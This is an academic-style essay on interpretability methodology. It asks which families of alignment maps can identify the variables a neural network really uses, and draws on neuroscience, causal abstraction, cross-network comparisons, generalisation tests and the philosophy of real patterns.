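A parasite joins causally unrelated directions, but *Parasite Features* says that "causally unrelated" is hard to define. It gives two conditions, either of which should normally be enough for directions to count as unrelated. The first is that the directions concern separate things in the training data, as gender and verb number do. We judge this from our knowledge of English, not from the model. The condition also can't settle the harder case of addition, because carrying a one affects the tens digit.

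The second condition is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the answer. We can test this, but only after deciding which directions to move along. In the gender example, u separates men from women, and swapping it changes the verb. It looks like a mixture only if we start with g and n. Someone who started with u and w could call g the mixture, since g = (u + w)/√2. The circuits M and M* had the same symmetry, and we can again break it by checking what the network reads. Later layers read n by itself, which gives us a reason to treat n as one of the model's variables that we don't have for u.

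This makes the definition partly circular. To call two directions unrelated, we need to know something about how the network uses them, which is what we were supposed to learn from the alignment map. But we don't need a full list of the network's variables. The researchers could move Llama's prompts around the plane and see that the natural difference between carrying and not carrying had no effect there, without knowing how Llama adds.

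The versions in which a carry was worth 1 to 9 avoid the definition. They work like the random labels Hewitt and Liang used for probes, showing that the map family can fit rules the model can't be following. But a family that fits false rules may also fit a true one, so this control doesn't refute the version in which a carry was worth 10.

The angle between the discriminative and steering directions is the weaker part of the geometric evidence, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. The paper treats the right angle between them, in the plane that the maps found, as a sign of a parasite. However, the lines along which gender and number are read are 90° apart in the coordinates g and n, and only about 9° apart in the coordinates g and 6g + n. Before relying on the angle, we have to decide which coordinates are right, and that was the original problem. Whether the natural inputs lie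 inside the regions for their own outputs is better evidence, because no invertible map can change it.

Ablation has a similar weakness. It removes something while holding the other variables fixed, and as M* showed, the effect depends on which ones those are. Ablating a plane at right angles to the rest of the activation is one choice among many. A network may also have a backup, so it could survive losing a variable it normally uses.

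Requiring a variable to pass these tests is therefore a further restriction on the maps, and it is partly conventional, because someone has to decide what to hold fixed and whether a drop of 0.3 percentage points counts as use. But it differs from requiring the map to be linear, because it excludes maps on evidence other than their swap scores. Llama could have lost its ability to add when the researchers removed the plane, and no convention ruled that out. The result concerns only this plane, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges, and the model may still represent the carried one non-linearly or elsewhere.

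## Maps measured between networks and between brains

Swaps and ablations test one network at a time, but comparing networks can also provide evidence about which maps to allow. Two networks that learn the same task from different random seeds end up with different weights, but some transformation may still map one network's activations onto the other's. If rotations can do this but no stricter class of maps can, we have a reason to allow rotations in an alignment map and nothing looser. We would then be choosing the map family by measurement, without first proposing an algorithm.

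The idea resembles Felix Klein's 1872 approach to geometry. Klein classified geometries by their transformations and counted a property as belonging to a geometry only if all of that geometry's transformations preserve it. If networks of one kind differ by a rotation, "some direction carries the variable" may be a fact about the kind, but "neuron 3 carries the variable" isn't.

Neuroscientists have taken this idea furthest, because no two brains match neuron for neuron.

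### Why neuroscientists fit linear maps

To test an image-recognition network as a model of vision, neuroscientists show the same images to the network and to an animal. They then fit a function that predicts the animal's recorded responses from the network's activations. Some fitting is almost always necessary, because the recordings are noisy and nobody knows in advance which neurons correspond to which part of the network.

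In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) explain why this function is usually linear. Linear regression needs little data and computing power. Researchers also argue that it makes comparisons between models fairer, that its weights are easier to interpret, and that it approximates what a later brain area could read.

Ivanova and colleagues reply that these arguments hold only for some research goals. A researcher predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans can use any map that works on new patients. But testing whether a visual area is more like an early or a late layer of a network requires a limited map, because a powerful one could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference.

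The argument from readout also has problems. A decoder that uses recordings from the whole brain doesn't correspond to any brain area, since no area reads from everywhere. Linear maps can be too strict, because real neurons may read non-linearly. Linear maps can also be too permissive. For example, a linear decoder can work out the orientation of lines that a person sees from fMRI scans, which track blood flow. It may do so from coarse biases across the scanned tissue, which differ from the brain's own processing of orientation and which no later neuron could read.

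Ivanova and colleagues recommend estimating how complex a map is, for example by how many examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear. This would help with interpreting failed searches, since accuracy that is still rising as data are added suggests too little data rather than a wrong hypothesis. Choosing a map by its purpose is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't determine which family of maps to use when the purpose is to find out which variables a brain or network has.

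### Other animals as the standard

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on the researcher's purpose. Its inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, reorderings of neurons are stricter than linear maps. A good model of the brain should then be indistinguishable from another animal under the same class of functions.

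Testing whether a model and a brain have the same features requires mapping in both directions. A model that contained everything in a mouse's visual cortex plus thousands of irrelevant features would predict the mouse's responses perfectly, but the mouse's responses couldn't predict the extra features.

A good class also has to keep different brain areas apart. To measure this, Thobani and colleagues use the score

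s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses in one animal and the same area's in others, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. To take invented numbers, a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 give a score of 0.75. A stricter map might raise them to 0.7 and 0.9, for a score of 0.22, and a looser one might lower them to 0.15 and 0.3, for a score of 0.5. Maps can therefore be too strict to tell areas apart, as well as too loose.

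The first population was a set of artificial networks with one architecture, based on a model of mouse vision. They differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their training data. Their non-linear function was softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. Before softplus, the activations of any two networks were nearly linearly related in every layer. After softplus, linear maps predicted one network's activations from another's only moderately well, but the relation was nearly linear again before the next layer's softplus. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation zippering.

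They used it to design a better map, which undoes softplus, applies a linear map, and then reapplies softplus. This map predicted the other network's activations much better than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples was not substantially more accurate, and it was worse at separating layers. Matching individual neurons was less accurate than linear regression and separated layers less well. So the best map was non-linear, but its only non-linear steps came from the networks' design. Someone choosing only between "linear" and "non-linear up to some bound" would have missed it.

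They then repeated the comparison on real brains.

| Population | Data | Map that worked best between members |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial networks | Activations for 10,000 images | Linear map with softplus undone and reapplied |
| 31 mice | Electrode recordings from 6 areas, 118 stimuli, 50 repeats | An approximate version of the same map |
| People | fMRI scans of 7 visual areas, 1,000 images | Linear regression |

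In the human data, the softplus version came close to linear regression but did no better. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect of the non-linear function. If so, the measured class of maps depends partly on the recording method.

They also compared only a few known types of map, so a stricter class might work just as well, and they expect that one does. Even with unlimited data, the definition doesn't fully determine the class. The strictest set of functions for the 31 mice in the sample would have at most 930 members, one for each ordered pair, and it would exclude a 32nd mouse. To extend it to the whole population, researchers have to decide what the 930 functions have in common. They can test that decision on new mice, so it isn't purely a convention.

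### When neurons are special

The realist's case for the identity map rested on non-linear functions, such as ReLU, that act on each neuron separately. Rotating the activation (1, −1) by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which then rotates to (0.71, 0.71). The order matters, so rotating the neurons changes what ReLU does. Reordering the neurons, or multiplying each by a positive number, gives the same result before or after ReLU. Where ReLU acts, the neurons are therefore privileged axes, meaning that ReLU acts differently along them than along other directions.

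Transformer blocks read from and write to the residual stream only through weight matrices. So, apart from details of normalisation, we could adjust those matrices to cancel out any rotation of the stream.

Even if neurons are privileged within each network, two networks might not have the same ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions they must. Their theory formalises an earlier idea of Cao and Yamins, that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more similar those solutions are. They define two relations between the numbers that enter the non-linear function in a layer of each network:

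- Weak alignment means that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's numbers into the other's on every input, without losing information.
- Strong alignment means that every neuron in one network has its own partner in the other with the same values, up to rescaling in the case of ReLU.

Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, every neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer has a partner. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and it affects the next layer.

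To see why, suppose network A has two neurons with inputs z1 and z2, and network B has the same inputs rotated by 45°, (z1 − z2)/√2 and (z1 + z2)/√2. The two networks are weakly aligned in this layer. ReLU puts a bend in a neuron's response where its input crosses zero. In A, the bends lie along the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, but in B they lie along z1 = z2 and z1 = −z2. These bends carry over to the next layer, and an affine map that loses no information can't remove a bend or move it to other inputs, so the networks can't be weakly aligned there too. Weak alignment in both layers requires the bends to coincide, so the neurons have to match.

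The theorem also sets a minimum on the share of neurons that match. Let d be the number of neurons in the layer, and let m be the fewest neurons that a network of that architecture can use and still solve the task to the required accuracy. Then at least m/d of the layer's neurons have partners. If a layer has 16 neurons and the task needs 12, at least 75% match. A harder task, in this sense, is one with a larger m.

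Yamins and Nayebi think that m/d is often moderate or high in real networks, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger. This is weak evidence, since a model may benefit from extra neurons during training and still work without many of them afterwards. They recommend measuring the ratio by removing neurons or narrowing layers.

According to a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned in a late layer, they are strongly aligned in the earlier layers being compared, provided those layers are minimal (roughly, that they have no redundant neurons). This can fail for a set of weights of measure zero, which random draws would almost never produce. Training doesn't draw weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours these exceptions, though they see no immediate reason why it should. They conclude that networks and brains probably had to converge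 if both are minimal solutions to hard tasks.

Minimality is a strong assumption here because it rules out many of the problematic cases. The circuit M* isn't minimal, since its output doesn't depend on D1, and neither is a language model with an extra gender neuron that the rest of the model doesn't use. The theorem has little bearing on networks that carry information they don't use, the same networks in which maps find spurious variables.

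The simulated networks of Thobani and colleagues also seem to fall short of strong alignment. Linear maps between them worked much worse after softplus than before it. If their neurons had matched one to one before softplus, they would also have matched after it, and the maps would have worked equally well at both points. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the drop to variation between seeds that the next layer removes, which suggests that these networks weren't minimal. But the theory may be approximately right, since Yamins and Nayebi cite studies of vision networks in which neurons matched better than chance.

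In transformers, they find that the result holds inside the attention and MLP branches but not in the residual stream, where only weak alignment carries over from layer to layer. They argue that an earlier study of vision transformers found no shared axes because it examined the residual stream. This helps the realist, who no longer has to prefer the identity map or linear maps everywhere, because neurons are the natural units inside an MLP while the residual stream has no special axes.

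However, privileged neurons don't have to carry one variable each. In the hand-built equality network, two neurons together represented "x1 equals x2", and in the trained network, finding that variable required a rotation. A second network with exactly the same neurons would need the same rotation. Strong alignment between neurons therefore supports using the identity map to compare networks, but not to find variables in them.

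### Transferring a variable to another network

Suppose researchers have found an algorithm's variables in one network, each in its own block of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves that a change of coordinates preserves every such arrangement if it applies an invertible function, however complicated, within each block and then reorders the coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one such arrangement, though it may preserve others.

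The XNOR translation from the circuit M to M* mixes two blocks. To set B1 to 0 in M*, we also had to give D2 a value that depended on B2, so an operation that only writes a constant in M depends on the circuit's current state in M*.

A linear map between two networks may mix blocks in this way, so a class of maps that predicts activations well can still be too loose to keep variables in separate places. A small test used one reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks, trained on artificial data with known factors. Only the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately were kept. Edits to one factor transferred from the reference to all four with an error of at most 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.007 for the same edits in the reference. So edits can transfer when the number and size of the blocks are right, but in this test both were fixed in advance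 to suit the data.

The freedom within blocks doesn't justify searching with unrestricted maps, because the theorem assumes a correct match and identifies what preserves it. If two networks match closely enough for interventions to transfer, a parasite feature in one will map to a parasite feature in the other.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. The method makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer, up to a linear map, to those of its original model or to those of the other model. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant is equally likely to be closer to either model and 0 if it is always closer to its original.

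The paper's first test used six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. Each algorithm had 100 versions with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. The average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Since every model solved the task, the method was measuring more than behaviour.

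The second test compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier research had found that the two families solve this task with different components. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This result is harder to interpret because models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.

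The paper also defines two algorithms as equivalent only relative to a class of alignment maps, so comparing networks under this definition still requires choosing that class.

### Which networks belong together

The measured family of maps depends on which systems are in the population. For exact copies of one network, the identity map is enough. For networks with different seeds, Thobani and colleagues needed linear maps and softplus. If the population includes every system that compares two pairs correctly, it includes both M and M*, so the family has to contain the XNOR translation between them. An analyst can therefore widen the family by adding systems to the population.

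Biology provides a reasonable population of mice to compare. A natural population for a network is the set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. However, developers seldom train a very large model more than once, so there may be no others to compare it with. It would also be strange if training more networks could change which variables an existing one has. This suggests treating the maps between networks as evidence about how a kind of network encodes information, not as a definition of what networks of that kind contain.

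The evidence is also hard to interpret if we don't know why networks agree. Yamins and Nayebi note that even untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance, so some agreement comes from architecture alone. They also discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which attributes similarities between image and text models to the single reality that both kinds of data describe. A sceptic could reply that people chose both the photographs and the text, so the similarities may reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world. The cause of agreement matters if we expect a network with a different design or different data to have the same variable, but not much if we claim only that these networks have it.

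Agreement also doesn't show that a network uses what it shares with others. If every sibling network had a gender neuron that the rest of the network didn't use, a map between them would still match those neurons perfectly. The mice in the experiment only looked at images, and nobody changed their neural activity to see what depended on it.

A map can also predict activations well but lose information the network needs. In the simplified onion code for sequences, the first three symbols enter the state at scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. If the symbols are independent, their shares of the variance are proportional to the squared scales (1, 0.16 and 0.0256), so the third symbol accounts for about 2%. A map between two such networks could lose the third symbol and still explain about 98% of the variance, although neither network could repeat the sequence without it.

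## New names and new inputs: whether a map predicts beyond the data it was fitted to

An alignment map that has memorised its fitting data should fail on new data, whereas one that follows the network's encoding should keep working. If so, researchers might not need to restrict the maps. They could search with any map, linear or not, and accept only the results that hold on new inputs.

### Names missing from the fitting data

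Sutter and colleagues tested this with indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. In their main experiment, the fitting and test data contained different sentences, but the same names could appear in both. In an appendix, they repeated the test on a middle layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with no names shared between the fitting and test data.

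Only the untrained model failed the test with new names. Non-linear maps had aligned it perfectly with the algorithm when the names overlapped, but even complex maps couldn't do so when the names were new. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still gave a perfect alignment and did better than the linear map, whose score Sutter and colleagues call "reasonably high". These appendix results don't show a general weakness of non-linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues seem to suggest one in their main discussion, where they say only that the learned map fails to generalise to new names.

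A likely reason for the failure is that an untrained model has no general way to copy a name from the sentence into its answer. The map has to learn separately which activations produce "Juana" and which produce "Kristi", and this doesn't help with other names. A trained model can already answer with either name, so the map only has to control which one it outputs.

Testing on new names therefore separated the trained model from the untrained one without limiting the map's complexity. But we could already reject the algorithm for the untrained model from its ordinary answers. The networks that researchers trained to use either "And-Or" or "And-Or-And" are a harder case, because both algorithms solve the task. Each object in that task was a list of random numbers, so almost every object in the test data was new. Non-linear maps still gave near-perfect scores to the algorithm that the researchers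 had not built in.

A trained network that compares objects may turn many different pairs into nearly the same activation, so the map could receive activations similar to those it was fitted to even when the objects are new. This can't be the whole explanation for why maps work on new objects, because complex maps also scored over 80% on them in an equality network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues leave open why their maps generalise as well as they do.

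Their theorem also limits what testing on new inputs can prove. The map it constructs works on every possible input, so it would never fail on a new one. A failure on new names is evidence against a particular map fitted to a sample, but not against the claim that some map exists. The proposal therefore has to be about maps researchers can learn from limited data, and its results will depend partly on how much data they use and how they search.

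### Native and foreign encodings

In the toy network with two hidden neurons, a new input can expose a poor map. The network computes "p and q", and rotations of its activation by −20° and −15° both passed all sixteen swaps. Now let 0.97 stand for "true" as well as 1. The network still answers correctly when either or both of its inputs are 0.97. Take (0, 1) as the base and swap in the first coordinate from a source whose inputs are both true:

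| Rotation | O with source (1, 1) | O with source (0.97, 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| −20° | 0.08, true | 0.04, true |
| −15° | 0.02, true | −0.02, false |

The −15° rotation mixes a little of q into the coordinate for p. This error was too small to change any answer on the original inputs, but it matters when the inputs are slightly weaker. A rotation by −19° still passes this swap, so the new input rules out some maps but leaves more than one.

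Geiger, Harding and Icard make a more general argument of this kind in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They point out that we usually see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after further training. Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, as the circuit M does, the same procedure should work for shapes and arrows as soon as the child can tell "up" from "down". The arrows only have to give the right value to the variable for the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect this to work if the variable has an encoding native to the system, but see little hope of it if the encoding is too foreign to how the system works.

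The circuit M* is a good test of this argument because it has B2, the variable for the second pair, only under a translation. Suppose the child turns each arrow into a value of A3 or A4. Then M* gives the right answers for arrows too, and the translation still holds, so the foreign encoding extends as well as the native one. The circuits differ if the child judges the arrows with a separate system that outputs only whether they match. In M, the child can connect this result to B2, and the last gate then computes the answer. M* has nowhere to connect it because D2 combines both comparisons in one gate, so the child would have to build a new gate that compares the result with D1. The argument therefore seems stronger as a claim about what a system can easily learn than as a claim about new inputs.

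Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025) for evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables, then used those variables to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. In one example, a model has to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the price may be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, but it could still cause the model to make mistakes. Roughly, models answer correctly when they match the new input to an algorithm they already have, and the located variables helped to predict when this would happen on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't give scores or name the other methods. Because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, their result also can't show whether linear maps predict better than non-linear ones.

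If we judge maps by how well they predict, the right family of maps may differ between systems. Geiger, Harding and Icard think it may well differ markedly between biological and artificial systems, and between sets of tasks. The Othello board and the stored sequences support this, since they needed different kinds of map.

Researchers could choose a family of maps empirically, by fitting maps from several families and keeping the family whose maps extend best to new inputs. They would then need further new inputs to test the variable itself, because otherwise they would be using the same result to choose the family and to confirm the variable. They would also have to decide what kind of new input to use, since a family that does best on new names might not do best on longer sentences or another language.

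### A test with only two inputs

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mistake that depends entirely on which inputs a researcher tests. A small network has two inputs, X1 and X2. A middle variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The researcher tests the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

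The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables, Y1, Y2 and Y3, each of which copies the one before. The researcher correctly matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to the output, but matches Y1 to X2, the input that does nothing. The algorithm then predicts the output from X2:

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention on the middle variable | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0 | 0 |
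| (1, 1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows use only the tested inputs, and the algorithm gets all of them right. The mistake appears only in the last two rows, where the inputs differ. Interventions on the middle variable don't reveal it, because they override whatever came before that variable.

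One commenter suggested attaching the condition "X1 equals X2" to the algorithm. Models often learn rules that hold for typical inputs and break on contrived ones, so an explanation could be useful within a stated range. The author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the algorithm a good account of how the network works. This seems right, because saying that X2 causes the output implies that changing X2 alone would change the output. That is a claim about the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), even if nobody ever tries them.

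Researchers can run into the same problem without noticing. If they studied Othello-GPT only on Black's moves, they could interpret the network as representing either "black" or "mine", because both labels would apply to the same pieces.

Adding the two missing inputs solves this puzzle, but another commenter on the post argued that the general problem remains. For any network and any finite list of tested inputs, there is a second network that behaves identically on all of them but differently on an untested input. An algorithm that fits the first network perfectly will fit the second equally well until someone tries that input. The author agreed and replied that researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

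### Goodman's emeralds

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" gives the general form of this problem. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before the date are blue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so we need some other reason to trust the first.

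Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have long used it to make predictions. The equivalent answer for alignment maps would favour linear ones, because researchers have used them most. Accepting that answer would make the choice depend on the habits of a young field and come close to admitting that the variables are stipulated.

With networks, we can sometimes base predictions on more than habit. A network that changes its behaviour at input n + 1 must have some part that responds differently from that point on, and researchers can look for that part in the weights. The LessWrong post gives the example of a network that adds its two inputs. Someone who knows this can predict its output on untried inputs, because nothing in the network could make it start doing something else.

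Here, though, knowledge of the mechanism justifies the prediction, whereas the proposal was to infer the mechanism from successful predictions. Nobody can read a large model's weights this way. New inputs can still rule out wrong hypotheses about such a model, but choosing among the remaining ones needs some other justification.

### Real patterns

Another response is to use a weaker standard for calling something real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A "glider" is a shape made of five "on" cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict where a glider will be after 400 steps without calculating every cell, as long as nothing gets in its way. The rules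 don't mention gliders, but on Dennett's view this reduction in calculation is enough to make them real.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply the idea to language. They hold that linguistic theory has identified many of the most important real patterns of language, and that these patterns have helped researchers understand both brains and language models. Anyone explaining how either handles language will, in practice, have to use or reinvent the concepts of linguistics. On this view, "the subject is plural" is a real variable of a language model if it lets us predict a lot of the model's behaviour from a short description.

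This standard is hard for alignment maps to meet, because the map counts as part of the description. Sutter and colleagues fitted their Pythia maps to a million swaps. Each swap has two possible answers, so a list of the answers takes a million bits. Activations in the 410-million-parameter model contain 1,024 numbers, and each swap replaces half of the coordinates the map produces. A linear map therefore has to specify a 512-dimensional subspace, which takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers. At four bits each, these numbers already take 1,048,576 bits, more than the list of answers.

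So a linear map of this size could, in principle, memorise its fitting data, and it saves space only if it also works on many other swaps. This partly answers the worry that restricted maps generalise only because they have too few adjustable numbers to memorise anything. That worry is fair for a rotation of two neurons, which has one angle to adjust, but the linear maps for Pythia had far more adjustable numbers. The obvious alternative explanation for their success with new names is that the trained model handles different names in a similar way.

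A pattern can save us a lot of work and still differ from what the model computes with. In the earlier example of a parasite feature, a swap changed "is" to "are" by joining an unused gender neuron to the direction for grammatical number. The values would be the same for "The duke" and "The duchess" as for "The man" and "The woman", so the map would keep its effect on any number of new singular subjects, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

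Someone who accepts Dennett's standard can reply that this is a poor pattern because it fails when we ask about anything else. For example, removing the gender neuron has no effect, and two feminine subjects still take "is". This reply is reasonable, but it extends the test from new inputs to new kinds of intervention.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compressible solutions, and that memorised answers sometimes give way to general methods during training. A simple algorithm that predicts a network well is therefore more likely, though not certain, to be the one the network learned.

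Dennett could accept that more than one pattern is real in the same data. Both B2 and D2 help to predict M*, so both could count as real. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the circuit, but it doesn't settle which of them M* uses.

### Random networks and unique explanations

Any test of prediction needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple probe trained on activations from BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. After training on 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, even on new sentences. The random model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words, so the probe could learn which words go with praise. Success on new data therefore didn't show that the model itself computed sentiment.

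The paper recommends a random network as a baseline. Researchers can answer different questions by comparing the trained model with one that has a single randomised block, with randomly rotated activations, or with a checkpoint from partway through training. The experiment with new names was informative because it included a random network. If Sutter and colleagues had tested only the trained model, we would have learned less from a perfect score, since untrained models also got perfect scores when the names overlapped.

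But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. It focuses mainly on identifiability, or whether the available observations could single out one explanation. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, they may make quite different predictions about new data, and which one a researcher reports will depend on small choices of method. The paper notes that exhaustive studies of toy models have found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks.

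It describes an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about a network, and asks researchers to state three things in advance:

- which questions the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts
- which explanations they will consider
- how they will measure errors

The range of inputs and interventions belongs to the first item, and the map family belongs to the second. A claim that a map "generalises" is incomplete without the first item, much as "M* implements M" was incomplete without a class of translations. Moving from a rule about maps to a rule about prediction therefore moves some of the choice from the second item to the first.

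The move still helps, because the paper recommends a different remedy for each problem. It recommends restricting the permitted explanations when many predictive models fit the same data, and asking richer questions when several mechanisms in a network could each produce the behaviour. A restriction can make an explanation unique without making it right. If we allowed only a rotation by −15° in the toy network, that map would be the only candidate, and it would pass all sixteen original swaps. Testing the input 0.97 was better, because the result could count against the map.

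Identifiability matters most to realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If two incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, a researcher who reports one of them hasn't extracted it from the network, even if it happens to be correct.

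Realists don't need a single description, however. We can describe M* in terms of D2 or, after the translation, in terms of B2, and the two descriptions predict the same result for every possible experiment. A realist can treat them as one explanation in two vocabularies. The two rotations of the toy network, by contrast, predicted different results for an experiment that we could run. Before anyone tried 0.97, there was already a fact about which rotation would fail, but nobody who had seen only the sixteen swaps could claim to have discovered it.
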